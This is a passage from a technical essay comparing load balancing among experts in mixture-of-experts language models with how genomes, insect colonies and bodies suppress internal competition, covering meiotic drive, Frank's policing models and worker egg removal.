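But assignments don't descend from one another. The next batch contains new tokens, which the router scores afresh, so no new assignment has a particular parent in the old batch. Earlier assignments affect later ones only by changing the parameters of the router and the experts. An assignment can also lower its expert's score for similar tokens, which happens if the expert did worse than the blend. And under gradient descent on the scores, growth per assignment slows towards zero as a type becomes rare, which wouldn't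 happen if each assignment copied itself at a rate set by its expert's advantage. The reply is therefore convincing only to someone who already counts trial-and-error learning as selection.

A different argument starts from gradient descent itself. Suppose a population has parameters $\theta$ and fitness $f(\theta)$, and a mutation adds a small random change $\varepsilon$ that is equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose also that a mutant takes over with probability one half plus $\beta$ times its fitness advantage, and that each mutation spreads or disappears before the next one arises. The advantage is roughly $\varepsilon \cdot \nabla f$, so the average change is

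$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\varepsilon\big(\tfrac{1}{2} + \beta\, \varepsilon \cdot \nabla f\big)\Big] = \beta \sigma^2\, \nabla f$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each entry of $\varepsilon$. Under these conditions, selection moves along the fitness gradient on average, as gradient descent moves along the gradient of the loss.

The usual objection to calling competition among experts natural selection is that gradient descent calculates a direction from derivatives instead of trying out a pool of variants and discarding the failures. Its random errors come from the choice of training examples, so they have a different pattern from random mutations.

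The answer to this objection hardly matters for experts, because even an exact comparison would make the whole model the unit of selection, meaning the entity whose differences in success drive the change. In the comparison, $f$ corresponds to the whole model's performance, and the candidates would be slightly different versions of the model. Experts would be parts of each candidate, as organs are parts of an animal. Although a layer contains a pool of experts, they aren't rival versions of the model.

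### Copying and removing experts

Engineers sometimes do copy or remove experts, which could supply the missing condition. The cases differ in three ways that matter for selection:

| Case | Do the copies vary? | Does success affect which experts multiply or survive? | Does success after the change affect training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra copies of busy experts in a deployed model | No | Yes | No |
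| Experts that start as copies of a dense network | Only if developers add differences, or once training separates them | No | Yes |
| Pruning after training | There are no copies | Yes | Only if training resumes |
| Adding and removing experts during training | Depends on the method | Yes | Yes |

DeepSeek duplicates busy experts when it serves DeepSeek-V3 to users, so that several processors can share their tokens. A high load does lead to more copies here, but the copies are exact and their parameters no longer change, so no differences can build up between them. Moving experts between devices during training also has no selective effect. *Themis* (2025) describes this kind of balancing as a way to even out the work without changing the training algorithm.

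Developers can also convert a trained dense model into a mixture of experts, a practice called upcycling. In the simplest version, which *EMO* (2026) describes, every expert starts as a copy of the same feed-forward network $F$. For a layer that applies the softmax after the top-k cut, the earlier formulas then give

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} p_i F(x) = F(x), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i\, \delta \cdot \big(F(x) - F(x)\big) = 0$$

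The model's behaviour is unchanged, but the prediction error doesn't push the router towards any particular copy. *Marco-MoE* (2026), a report on a family of multilingual models, argues that identical copies have difficulty specialising because their initial gradients don't differ. That is slightly too strong, because copies that receive different tokens get different gradients, although the tokens are at first divided arbitrarily.

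Developers often add variation for this reason. The *Marco-MoE* models start with some of each expert's parameters reset at random. *SPRI* (2026) warns that unstructured changes can damage what the dense model had learned, much as large random mutations usually harm an organism.

*Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) gives an extreme example from a project that grew a small dense model into one with about 120 billion parameters. One method rotated the dense network's parameters to make the experts as different as possible. The loss started near 12, which is what random guessing among the model's 131,072 vocabulary entries would give. The dense model's loss had been about 2.9, and the loss started between 5.0 and 5.8 when the experts were built from overlapping subsets of its neurons. These figures come from session records, and the saved comparison no longer exists.

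Shravan also tried to expand a layer from 20 experts to 460 by making about 23 slightly altered copies of each. The router could barely distinguish copies of the same expert, so it favored one from each group early on and sent the others too few tokens for them to diverge. Over a few hundred steps, the number of dead experts rose from 27 to 168. The ten busiest experts together received only about 10% of the routing, so this was not the usual collapse onto a few experts. When the router chose experts partly at random during the early steps, none died.

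This case is the closest to natural selection. The clones varied, some crowded out others, and those that won tokens got more training. But there was only one round of copying, which included every original expert regardless of its success, and the winners left no copies. Their lead probably came more from small accidents in the early scores than from better predictions, and biologists call that kind of change drift. The evidence is also weak, because the count of dead experts comes from session records and the released model used a different starting method. Saved logs from that model do show a similar early concentration of routing.

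*EMO* adds experts in several stages, on a schedule fixed in advance. Repeated expansion could become selection in the full sense if each stage made more copies of successful experts than of unsuccessful ones, with small changes to each copy, but a schedule alone doesn't ensure this.

Pruning removes experts selectively. *A Survey on Inference Optimization Techniques for Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) describes methods that delete experts from a trained model or merge similar ones. If training has ended, the remaining experts gain at most extra tokens from a removal, and they can't learn from those tokens.

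Removing experts during training has more lasting effects. *Dynamic Mixture of Experts* (2024) deletes experts that receive no tokens and adds new ones when some tokens activate no expert. It sets a new expert's router direction from those tokens so that they will be routed to it. An expert's survival therefore depends on receiving tokens, but a new expert doesn't inherit its router direction from a successful one.

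*How Many Experts Are Enough?* (2025) adds experts by duplication during the first tenth of training. Its algorithm tests an added expert by temporarily disabling it, and deletes the expert if the model's loss doesn't rise. Combined with further training, this process has variation, copying and selective survival, so it would be at least a marginal case by Godfrey-Smith's standard. It also measures what an expert contributes, whereas most methods look only at how often the router uses it.

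### Whether a dominant expert gains at the model's expense

In biology, a part cheats when it spreads in a way that harms the whole, as a cancer cell does. A dominant expert may look similar, since it receives tokens that would otherwise go to other experts and can make the model perform worse than it would have with balanced training.

The argument against calling this cheating is that every update from the prediction error, including the updates to the router's scores, follows the loss of the whole model. Experts get no separate reward for having a large load.

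Collapse can still happen because the gradient depends only on how well the experts perform now. Suppose expert A has an error of 1.0 on some kind of token and expert B has an error of 1.2. With enough training, A could reach 0.8 and B could reach 0.5. The router favours A because its error is currently lower, so A gets the training and B never reaches 0.5. The model ends up worse than it could have been, even though each step reduced its error.

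The training experiments mostly fit this description. Shazeer and colleagues' collapsed model performed like a much smaller balanced one, so collapse seems only to have wasted parameters. When Wang, Xu and colleagues blocked a single dominant expert in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the model answered far fewer exam questions correctly. Blocking an expert that only exploited the model should have done less harm. This test isn't decisive, though, because other parts of a network can come to depend on an expert even if a different arrangement would have been better.

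The argument from the training signal also has a serious gap, because the loss doesn't measure everything that determines an expert's share of tokens. Under top-k selection, the loss never compares the chosen experts with the ones left out. An update that rightly raises an expert's score on one token also raises it on similar tokens, including some that another expert would handle better. Such misrouting can do considerable harm, as in Pavlitska and colleagues' image networks, where some experts resisted attacks better alone than the complete network did.

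Cheating in biology doesn't require intent. Some genes get into more than half of an animal's offspring by disabling sperm that lack them, and they can spread even if they make the animal less healthy. They count as cheats because their success doesn't depend on what they contribute to the whole animal. By that standard, an expert that keeps its tokens only because the router never sends them to a better one has an undeserved advantage, and the model performs worse as a result.

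Ordinary collapse still differs from the spread of a cheating gene. Such a gene spreads because it cheats, so selection preserves and improves whatever lets it cheat. In ordinary training, an expert can gain an undeserved advantage as a side effect and keep it, but gradient descent doesn't favour changes because they win tokens. If a higher score makes the output worse on a token the expert has won, the gradient pushes the score back down, so the expert doesn't get better at taking tokens it shouldn't have. "Lock-in" is therefore the better description of ordinary collapse.

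That could change if engineers added a second rule that rewards success by another measure. For example, if the busiest experts left altered copies during training, changes that attracted tokens without improving predictions could spread. Shah and Khan's fitness formula has a related flaw. It takes the absolute value of the gradient, so a neuron scores well if the loss is sensitive to its mass, even when more mass would increase the loss. *How Many Experts Are Enough?* uses a safer test, which keeps an expert only if it reduces the model's loss.

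### Experts that activate themselves

A router scores experts from outside. In some newer designs, each expert produces its own score, which makes it easier to see how an expert could win tokens without doing better work. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy-of-Experts Models*, remove the router. Each expert $i$ multiplies the hidden vector $x$ by a small matrix $D_i$, and the length of the result is its score:

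$$s_i = \lVert x D_i \rVert$$

The experts with the k longest vectors continue their computation, and a softmax over their scores sets the weights. The idea is that an expert responds strongly to inputs it can handle.

Nothing in the architecture guarantees this. The next step multiplies $xD_i$ by a second matrix $U_i$, and the rest of the expert's computation depends on $D_i$ only through the product $xD_iU_i$. Doubling every entry of $D_i$ and halving every entry of $U_i$ leaves the expert's output unchanged but doubles its score on every token. So an expert could in principle win far more tokens without getting better at processing them.

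Training might also be slow to correct this. If two experts have scores of 12 and 10, doubling the second expert's score to 20 gives it 99.97% of the weight between them. The gradient that compares their outputs contains the product of their two weights, which is about 750 times smaller than it would be with equal weights. If the first expert falls out of the top k, the comparison stops.

In existing models, the experts with the strongest internal signals are not always the ones that perform best. Lv and colleagues removed the routers from two trained models and chose experts by the size of their internal signals instead. They tried measuring the signal at several places in the network. With the best choice of place, Mixtral scored 66.7% on the MMLU test, compared with 70.4% with its router, and Phi-3.5-MoE scored 38.0%, compared with 78.2%. Neither model had been trained with this method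 of selection, so the results are better evidence about the signals that experts develop by default than about those in a model built for the method.

Lv and colleagues then trained models with self-scoring experts from scratch and checked whether any experts became "egoistic", producing consistently larger signals than the others. They tracked each expert's average signal in models with 732 million parameters and eight experts per layer. Apart from a brief period at the start, experts in the same layer had similar averages. Without a load-balancing loss, some experts in the middle and upper layers began with much weaker signals than the rest but caught up during training. They caught up sooner when the loss was used.

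The loads were also fairly even. Without a load-balancing loss, they were more even in 11 of 12 layers than in a comparable model with a router. With the loss, the average entropy of the loads was 2.023 in the self-scoring model and 2.015 in the model with a router, out of a maximum of about 2.08. The self-scoring model had a higher average score on eight language tests, with 44.1% versus 43.3% without the loss and 44.5% versus 43.7% with it.

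This is moderately good evidence against runaway signals, especially because the early imbalance corrected itself without a balancing rule. But all the experts started at the same random scale, which may partly explain their similar averages. An expert could also have a normal average and still signal too strongly on particular kinds of token. A more direct test would be to double one expert's $D_i$ and halve its $U_i$ partway through training, then check whether its extra tokens made the predictions worse and how long the advantage lasted.

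Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts*, go further and also remove top-k selection and the softmax. Each expert subtracts a learned threshold $b_i$ from its signal and sets negative results to zero:

$$G_i(x) = \max\big(0,\ \lVert x D_i \rVert - b_i\big)$$

An expert is active whenever $G_i$ reaches a fixed cutoff, whatever the other experts do, so experts no longer compete for a set number of places on each token. But they still share a budget, because a penalty grows when the total number of activations exceeds a target.

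In this design, an expert's signal is harder to exaggerate without affecting the loss, because the layer multiplies the expert's output by $G_i$ and a stronger signal therefore makes the output larger. Halving the expert's output matrix and $U_i$ while doubling $D_i$ and $b_i$ would cancel this effect. The expert's contribution to tokens it already handled would stay the same, but it would reach the cutoff on more tokens. There is no obvious reason for gradient descent to produce this coordinated change in four sets of parameters, particularly when extra activations add to the penalty.

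Liu and colleagues tested two versions of the penalty. One targets experts that are active too often, and the other targets tokens that activate too many experts. With only the second, a few experts became much busier than the rest, because that penalty doesn't target busy experts. Perplexity was 28.41 with only the second version, 28.43 with only the first, and 28.34 with an equal mix. If the busy experts had been winning tokens through exaggerated signals and processing them poorly, perplexity should have been clearly higher with only the second version. It was almost the same with either version alone, so the uneven loads did no visible harm, although a test on this small model can't rule out a modest effect.

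## How organisms and colonies suppress internal competition

Cheating genes spread at their carriers' expense, and similar conflicts arise between the cells of a body and between the workers of an insect colony. Organisms and colonies still work well most of the time, partly because they have mechanisms that keep some parts from gaining at the expense of others. Some mechanisms give every part an equal chance, so that competing brings no gain, and others block or destroy the parts that compete.

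### Fair meiosis and the genes that break it

Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, separates the copies, and each normally has an even chance of reaching any given offspring. A mutation in one copy can therefore reach more offspring on average only by helping the animal have more of them, which benefits its other genes too. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, suggests that biologists first recognised from this case that removing competition within a group can unite its members' interests.

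When a cheating gene gets more than this even chance, biologists call it meiotic drive. Suppose a driving gene reaches 95% of a carrier's offspring but cuts the number of offspring from ten to eight. The carrier then passes on 7.6 copies on average instead of 5, so the gene spreads even though its carriers have fewer offspring. Leigh (1977) points out in *How does selection reconcile individual advantage with the good of the group?* that such a gene can spread through a population even if it raises the death rate.

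One well-studied driver is the t haplotype, a large block of genes on chromosome 17 in house mice. In laboratory crosses reported in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, males with one t copy and one normal copy passed the t copy to 89.7% of 175 offspring when they mated with normal females. Females with one t copy passed it to 51.8% of 203 offspring, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. *Bypassing Mendel's First Law*, a review of drive in mammals, reports rates as high as 99% for males. These males make equal numbers of t-bearing and normal sperm, but genes in the block impair the swimming of the normal sperm and protect the t-bearing sperm.

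With such an advantage, the t haplotype should be in almost every mouse unless something holds it back. Yet *Two isoforms of the RAC-specific guanine nucleotide exchange factor TIAM2 act oppositely*, a study of the genes involved, reports that only about 10% of wild mice carry it. This is partly because most versions also carry mutations that kill any mouse with two copies of the same version, as *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* explains.

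Fruit flies have a driver called Segregation Distorter, or SD, which kills sperm carrying a sensitive form of Responder, a long run of repeated DNA. Only chromosomes with more than about 100 repeats are vulnerable. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, tested an SD chromosome that all of a male's offspring inherited when nothing suppressed it. How SD kills sperm is still unclear, although Edvalson, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter*, link the killing to RNA made from the Responder repeats. SD exists in most fruit-fly populations, but at frequencies below 10%.

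### Suppressors elsewhere in the genome

Most of a male fly's other genes gain nothing from SD. A gene on a different chromosome is as likely to be in the sperm that die as in those that survive, and it loses if the killing makes the male less fertile. A mutation that stops the killing can therefore spread.

Chang and colleagues looked for such suppressors in 90 inbred strains descended from wild flies in North Carolina. They crossed each strain with SD flies and counted how many of the resulting males' offspring inherited SD. Only two strains appeared to have an insensitive target. Of the other 88, 74 reduced SD's transmission to below 90%, the study's threshold for suppression, although the paper's summary gives a lower count of 52 of the 90 strains. The threshold is lenient, since an SD chromosome that reached 85% of offspring would count as suppressed but still have a large advantage.

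They also traced one strong suppressor to a short stretch of the X chromosome. Males carrying SD averaged 225 offspring with this suppressor and 104 without it, which is direct evidence that a suppressor can have a net benefit when SD is present.

It is less certain that suppressors are the main reason SD is rare. SD chromosomes also carry harmful mutations, which would limit their spread even without suppressors. Suppressors are also common in some populations without SD, such as one in Texas, so some suppressors may have spread for other reasons.

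Suppression can also be hard to notice while it works. In *B chromosomes reveal a female meiotic drive suppression system in Drosophila melanogaster*, Hanlon and Hawley (2023) studied small, non-essential chromosomes that female fruit flies normally transmit without bias. Transmission became biased when the flies lacked a working copy of one gene and carried a particular rearranged chromosome, so fair meiosis in these flies evidently depends on genes that suppress such bias.

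### The parliament of genes

In his 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*, Leigh argued that such conflicts should normally end in suppression. A gene that gains by harming the organism also harms most of the other genes in it, so selection favours suppressors at all those other places in the genome, and with so many places, one is likely to arise. Leigh compared the genome to a parliament whose majority prevents "cabals of a few" from profiting at the expense of the rest.

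Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, turned this into a mathematical model of what they call trait distorters, genes that increase their own transmission by changing some trait of the organism. For example, a gene on a male's X chromosome can cause him to have mostly daughters, who inherit that chromosome, while sons do not.

Let $k$ be the strength of the distortion. An animal with one copy of the distorter passes it to a fraction $(1+t)/2$ of its offspring, where $t$ rises with $k$, but has fewer offspring by a fraction $c_{\text{trait}}$, which also rises with $k$. The distorter spreads from rarity if

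$$(1+t)(1-c_{\text{trait}}) > 1$$

A suppressor elsewhere in the genome switches the distorter off at a cost $c_{\text{sup}}$ to the animal. It spreads if $c_{\text{sup}} < c_{\text{trait}}$, that is, if suppression costs less than the distortion it prevents. In one of Scott and West's examples, $t = k$, $c_{\text{trait}} = k/2$ and $c_{\text{sup}} = 0.1$:

| Strength of distorter | Offspring that inherit it | Loss of offspring | Outcome |
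|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 5% | It spreads, and a suppressor would cost more than it saves |
| 0.6 | 80% | 30% | It spreads at first, then a suppressor spreads and the distorter disappears |

A weak distorter can persist, but it does little damage. It is also unlikely to stay weak, because selection favours stronger versions, which reach more offspring. In this example, selection keeps favouring stronger distorters well past a strength of 0.2, above which it also favours suppressors. Distorters therefore tend to become strong enough for suppressors to eliminate them.

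The argument so far assumes that a suppressor is always available. Scott and West also modelled a genome in which distorters and suppressors keep arising by mutation. A fraction $\theta$ of the genome would gain from distorting a given trait and can produce distorters, and the rest can produce suppressors. If $\rho_D$ and $\rho_S$ are the rates at which they arise at each place in the genome, the average distortion over long periods is about

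$$k\,\frac{\theta\, \rho_D}{(1-\theta)\,\rho_S}$$

The fraction multiplying $k$ is the proportion of time that a distorter is active before its suppressor arises. In human females, the genes that would gain from a surplus of daughters make up about 4% of the genome. If distorters and suppressors arise equally easily, the average distortion is about 4% of $k$. If suppressors arise a tenth as easily, it is about 42%. The majority's advantage therefore depends on both its share of the genome and how easily suppressors evolve. A larger genome does not change the average distortion, because it produces more distorters and more suppressors.

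Evidence from fruit flies fits the model. Most species known to have a driving X chromosome also have suppressors of it. Crosses between species can produce offspring with very uneven sex ratios, apparently because the hybrids inherit distorters without the matching suppressors. This suggests that suppressors were masking the distorters in the parent species, though we can't tell from the crosses how much damage the distorters did before the suppressors arose.

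SD falls outside this model because it gains by killing rival sperm directly, and any other harm to the fly is as bad for SD as for the rest of the genome. Suppressors of SD show that other genes can act against a driver, but they don't test Scott and West's prediction about traits.

### Equal shares and the output of the group

Most groups have no built-in majority like the one in a genome, so their members have to restrain one another in some other way. Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, asked how the first self-copying molecules could have formed cooperative groups without parasites destroying them. The resulting model applies to any group whose members compete with one another but also depend on what the group produces. In the 2003 version, a member's fitness is

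$$w = (1 - ca - dz)\left[\bar a + (1-\bar a)\frac{z}{\bar z}\right]\Big[1 - (1-\bar a)\,\bar z\Big]$$

Here $z$ is how strongly the member competes for the group's resources, and $a$ is how much it invests in policing, which means stopping others from competing. A bar marks the average over the group. The losses from policing and competing are $c$ and $d$.

The first factor is the vigour the member has left after these costs. The second is its share of the resources, where 1 is an equal share. Policing divides a fraction $\bar a$ of the resources equally, and members get the rest in proportion to how strongly they compete. The third factor is the group's output, which falls with any competition that policing doesn't stop.

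In a group of four with no policing and no costs, if every member has a competitiveness of 0.4, the group's output and each member's fitness are both 0.6. If one member doubles its competitiveness to 0.8, the average rises to 0.5 and the output falls to 0.5. But that member now gets 1.6 times an equal share, so its fitness rises to 0.8, while the others' falls to 0.4.

Now suppose that some mechanism makes all shares equal but does not prevent competition from lowering the output. (Frank's policing does both at once, so this case separates the two effects.) Each member's fitness then equals the group's output, $1 - \bar z$:

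| One member's competitiveness (others at 0.4) | Its fitness, unequal shares | Each other member's fitness, unequal shares | Everyone's fitness, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

A group member does best by competing harder when its share depends on competition, but when shares are equal, it can gain only by raising the output of the whole group, in this case by competing less. Fair meiosis equalizes shares among genes by giving each copy of a gene the same chance of being passed on.

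A mechanism that benefits the group may not evolve, because the members who provide it lose some fitness by doing so. Frank finds that policing spreads from zero when $r < 1 - c$, where $c$ is the fitness a member loses by policing and $r$ is its relatedness to the group, counting itself. In a group of four unrelated members, $r$ is 1/4. The result assumes that members lose nothing directly by competing.

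The condition comes from comparing a small loss with a small gain. Without policing, competitiveness settles at $1 - r$ and everyone has a fitness of $r$. A member that adds a small amount $\varepsilon$ of policing loses $c\varepsilon r$ in fitness. On average, this raises its group's policing by $r\varepsilon$ and the group's output by $r\varepsilon(1-r)$. The gain exceeds the loss when $1 - r > c$. Policing can therefore evolve in a group of four unrelated members whenever $c$ is below 0.75, but in a group with a relatedness of 0.9 only when $c$ is below 0.1.

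Policing can evolve more easily among strangers than among relatives, because relatives restrain themselves and leave less competition to prevent. *The evolution of competition and policing* (Brandvain and Wade, 2007) separates two effects of relatedness in a genetic model of families. At a fixed level of competition, closer relatedness favours policing, because its benefits go to others who are likely to carry the same genes. But lower relatedness also increases competition, which makes policing more valuable, and this second effect can be larger.

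They also found that individuals that police and individuals that don't can coexist stably. New mutations could eventually move the population to the outcome Frank calculated, but this would take on the order of 1/(mutation rate)² generations. With one mutation per 100,000 copies, that is around ten billion generations. Frank's result is therefore a better guide to which conditions favour policing than to how much policing to expect in a real species.

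### Workers that remove eggs

In ants, bees and wasps, unfertilised eggs develop into males, so workers can have sons without mating. In some species, other workers eat these eggs. Biologists call this worker policing and have traditionally explained it as a way of favouring closer relatives.

On the scale that Frank uses, a worker's relatedness is 1 to her own sons, 1/2 to the queen's sons and $1/4 + 1/(2n)$ to other workers' sons. Here $n$ is the effective number of males with which the queen has mated. The more there are, the more workers are half-sisters instead of full sisters:

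| Queen's mates | Relatedness to queen's sons | Relatedness to other workers' sons | Does replacing a worker's son with a queen's son favour closer relatives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | No |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No difference |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Yes |

Honeybee queens mate with many males, so their workers would be expected to police one another. Frank cites experiments by Ratnieks and Visscher (1989) in which honeybee workers recognised and removed eggs laid by other workers. Similarly, workers sometimes produce many of the males in species whose queens mate once, but rarely do so in species whose queens mate several times.

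A second explanation is that egg-laying workers reduce the colony's efficiency. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that biologists have given this too little attention, and *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) makes a similar case. The two explanations are compatible. In Frank's model, selection favors policing if the number of queen's sons lost for each worker's son, multiplied by 1/2, exceeds the relatedness to other workers' sons. If the queen has mated once, the colony must lose more than 1.5 queen's sons for each worker's son. Policing could then spread even though it replaces closer relatives with more distant ones.

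*Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that *Camponotus floridanus* workers from large, established colonies destroyed worker-laid eggs, but workers from newly founded colonies did not. Relatedness is the same at both stages, so it can't explain the change. Efficiency doesn't easily explain it either, because egg-laying by workers should do the most harm in new colonies.

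Egg destruction by workers may not have evolved as policing in the ant *Camponotus floridanus*. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* notes that workers very rarely lay eggs while a fertile queen is present. Even without a queen, workers from established colonies took about 60 days to lay their first eggs, and 32% to 58% of the groups laid none within 160 days. Workers may instead destroy any unfamiliar egg, just as they attack ants from other nests.

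Worker policing also differs from the policing in Frank's general model. It transfers reproduction from workers to the queen, but doesn't directly raise the group's output. Workers who can't reproduce might put more effort into the colony, but Frank noted in 2003 that nobody had shown this. Workers also still have a reason to lay eggs, since a worker is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's.

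### Restraint of cell lineages

An animal's body usually grows from one fertilised egg, so its cells start out genetically almost identical. In Frank's terms, their relatedness is close to 1, and they should need little policing. But mutations arise as cells divide, and a mutated cell line can gain an advantage by producing more of the eggs or sperm, or by multiplying within the body.

Many animals limit the first kind of advantage by setting aside the cells that will form eggs and sperm early in development. Frank credits the biologist Leo Buss with suggesting in 1987 that this separation keeps lines of cells from competing. A mutated line in the skin or liver can't put descendants into the next generation, however much it multiplies. Early separation also means fewer cell divisions before eggs and sperm form, so there are fewer chances for mutations.

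It doesn't prevent cancer, because a tumour can grow without leaving descendants in the next generation. To prevent cancer, the body relies partly on programmed cell death, in which damaged or abnormal cells destroy themselves.

A small change in the death rate can determine whether a mutated cell line grows or shrinks. Suppose each dividing cell in healthy tissue leaves an average of one dividing cell after each round of division, so their number stays constant. A mutated line that leaves 1.1 would grow almost 14,000-fold in 100 rounds. If programmed cell death removed a tenth of the line's cells in each round, the average would fall to 0.99, and the line would shrink to about 37% of its original size over the same period.

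Cancers often carry mutations that disable this process, since any cell that escapes it leaves more descendants in the tumour. But a tumour normally dies with its host, so the next generation doesn't inherit its ways of escaping. A driving gene passes from parent to offspring, so it can improve for much longer. Biologists think the t haplotype has existed for 1.5 to 2 million years, according to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*.

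### Costs and evasion

SD and the t haplotype both have features that strengthen or preserve drive. Chang and colleagues list at least three genetic elements that enhance SD's drive, and losing any of them weakens it. These elements work best together, but meiosis normally reshuffles genes between paired chromosomes, which would separate them. SD chromosomes often contain inversions, stretches of DNA in reversed order, which largely prevent this reshuffling. The t haplotype has four inversions. Reshuffling also helps remove harmful mutations, so these can build up in an inverted region.

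Drivers can keep evolving after suppressors appear. *Large-Scale Selective Sweep among Segregation Distorter Chromosomes in African Populations* reports that selection spread one variant widely among SD chromosomes in Africa. That alone doesn't show that the variant had escaped a suppressor. But suppressors differ in how well they work against different SD chromosomes, which may be why the North Carolina flies have so many suppressors.

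In groups of animals, policing uses up the resources of the individual that does it but benefits every member, so within a group those that leave policing to others do better. Frank's models suggest that two things can sustain policing anyway. Competition between groups favours groups with more policing. Policing also takes a smaller fraction of a strong individual's resources than of a weak one's, so even small differences in strength can lead the strong to do most of it.

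Equalising competitors' chances can be harder to evolve than blocking harmful behaviour. For example, the microbes inside many animals compete to reach the next host. A host benefits at once if it stops this competition from damaging its tissues, but it gains nothing immediately from randomising which microbes get passed on, because the microbes become less competitive only over many generations. Frank concludes that selection would favour a host that randomises only if groups of hosts competed strongly enough over that period.

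Finally, policing can make members compete harder. If it cancels part of the effect of competing, and competing costs little, selection can favour more competition to make up for the loss. With no cost of competing, Frank's expression implies that competitiveness settles at

$$z = \frac{1-r}{r + (1-r)(1-\bar a)}$$

For four unrelated members, this gives:

| Average policing | Competitiveness | Group's output | Output if policing suddenly stopped |
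|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.40 | below zero |
| 0.9 | 2.31 | 0.77 | below zero |

Policing still raises the output here, but members have become so competitive that the group could not survive without it. This increase in competitiveness would be smaller if competing substantially harmed the members who did it, because they would suffer the full harm while policing cancelled most of the benefit.

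## How balancing methods compare with biological conflict suppression

Balancing methods and biological conflict suppression both limit how far one part can get ahead of the others. The pairings in this table are this report's own. Frank's papers on policing don't discuss neural networks, and the papers that introduced the balancing methods explain them in terms of training and hardware.

| Balancing method | Biological counterpart | What the rule measures | What acts | What the restrained part loses | Where the match fails |
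|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random or hash assignment | The lottery of fair meiosis | At most the token's identity | A fixed table or a random draw | The chance to win tokens with higher scores | A hash table draws once, before training |
| Capacity limit | A cap on one individual's share of reproduction | Tokens sent to each expert in a batch | The layer's code | Tokens above the cap | Rivals don't usually get those tokens |
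| Load-balancing loss | Graded policing | Loads and mean probabilities | Gradient descent on the router | Some of its router score | No expert pays for the policing |
| Routing biases | Feedback control, as in a neuron's firing threshold | Whether each load is above or below average | A counter that changes after each batch | Tokens near the cutoff | Neurons can have different targets |

Hash assignment resembles fair meiosis because an expert can't gain tokens by scoring higher than other experts. But meiosis randomises only which copy of a gene reaches an egg or sperm, and doesn't change the gene's function. Fan and colleagues' constantly changing random router randomised what each expert did as well as its share of tokens, and its perplexity was a full point worse than a collapsed model's. A hash table avoids this problem because its random assignment is drawn only once, so each expert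 gets the same kinds of token throughout training.

Frank describes the biologist Richard Alexander's suggestion that socially imposed monogamy evens out reproduction, especially among young men, who would otherwise compete the most. This cap of one wife per man leaves more potential partners for other men. A capacity limit on experts usually doesn't help the idle ones in this way, because overflow tokens skip all of the layer's experts, so the idle experts still learn nothing. Eigen and colleagues' early rule is a closer match, since it temporarily shut out an overused expert and gave its weight to the others.

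The load-balancing loss and policing in Frank's model can both vary in strength, and full strength isn't always best for either, though for different reasons. In Frank's model, members that police lose fitness. No expert suffers a similar loss from load balancing, but too strong a penalty makes the whole model predict worse. Engineers impose the penalty from outside, so Frank's condition for policing to spread has no counterpart in a router.

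Engineers who train mixture-of-experts models resemble a host that could randomise which microbes it passes on. Natural selection may not favour such randomising because the benefit comes so late, but engineers can compare finished models and keep a balancing rule that improves them only at the end of training.

Frank compares group members that have become more competitive under policing to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless until someone brings it to the surface. If balancing built up a similar hidden pressure among experts, loads should become very uneven when it stops. Two earlier experiments show little sign of this. Lewis and colleagues dropped forced assignment after training, and the router still spread tokens fairly evenly. Eigen and colleagues kept training without their balancing rule, and the finished network used every combination of experts. A larger model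 might behave differently.

### What equal shares would have to align

The main reason to compare balancing with policing is Frank's result that equal shares align the interests of a group's members. In that model, a member's fitness is its share $s$ of the resources times the group's output $G$. If it competes slightly harder, its fitness changes by

$$\frac{dw}{dz} = G\,\frac{ds}{dz} + s\,\frac{dG}{dz}$$

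In the earlier group of four, where every member has a competitiveness of 0.4, the gain in share contributes +1.125 and the loss of output contributes −0.25. Equal shares remove the first term, leaving only −0.25.

Expert training has no counterpart to the first term. An expert's load affects how many tokens contribute to its gradient, but every contribution comes from the whole model's loss. In this sense, an expert has no separate objective that equal loads could align with the model's.

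A load-balancing loss can even work against that alignment. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) warns that the loss can harm the main task if its gradients conflict with specialisation.

The more direct, practical reasons for balancing are to prevent collapse and to keep the hardware evenly busy. Li points out that these are different aims, since a model may predict best when some experts do more work than others.

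Equal shares do not seem to be valuable in themselves, since enforcing them can hurt training even when the data is divided equally. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) tested simple linear experts on artificial data from a known number of sources. When every source supplied the same share of the data, a penalty for uneven use could still reduce the number of training runs that succeeded within the available time. The penalty also made experts harder to remove, because strongly balanced models needed nearly all of theirs, while models trained without it needed only about as many experts as there were sources.

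### The best case for conflict

The gradient is computed from the loss at the current step, but developers care about the finished model. An expert that does well early can take training away from another that would eventually have done better. One expert's success can therefore conflict with the success of the whole model, even though neither has any aims.

Frank's model of ostracism has a similar structure, although applying it to experts is a step proposed here. Cooperative members pay to expel selfish ones in a first period and benefit from a more cooperative group in a second. Such policing can spread from zero if

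$$c < \frac{K(d-r)}{1-d}$$

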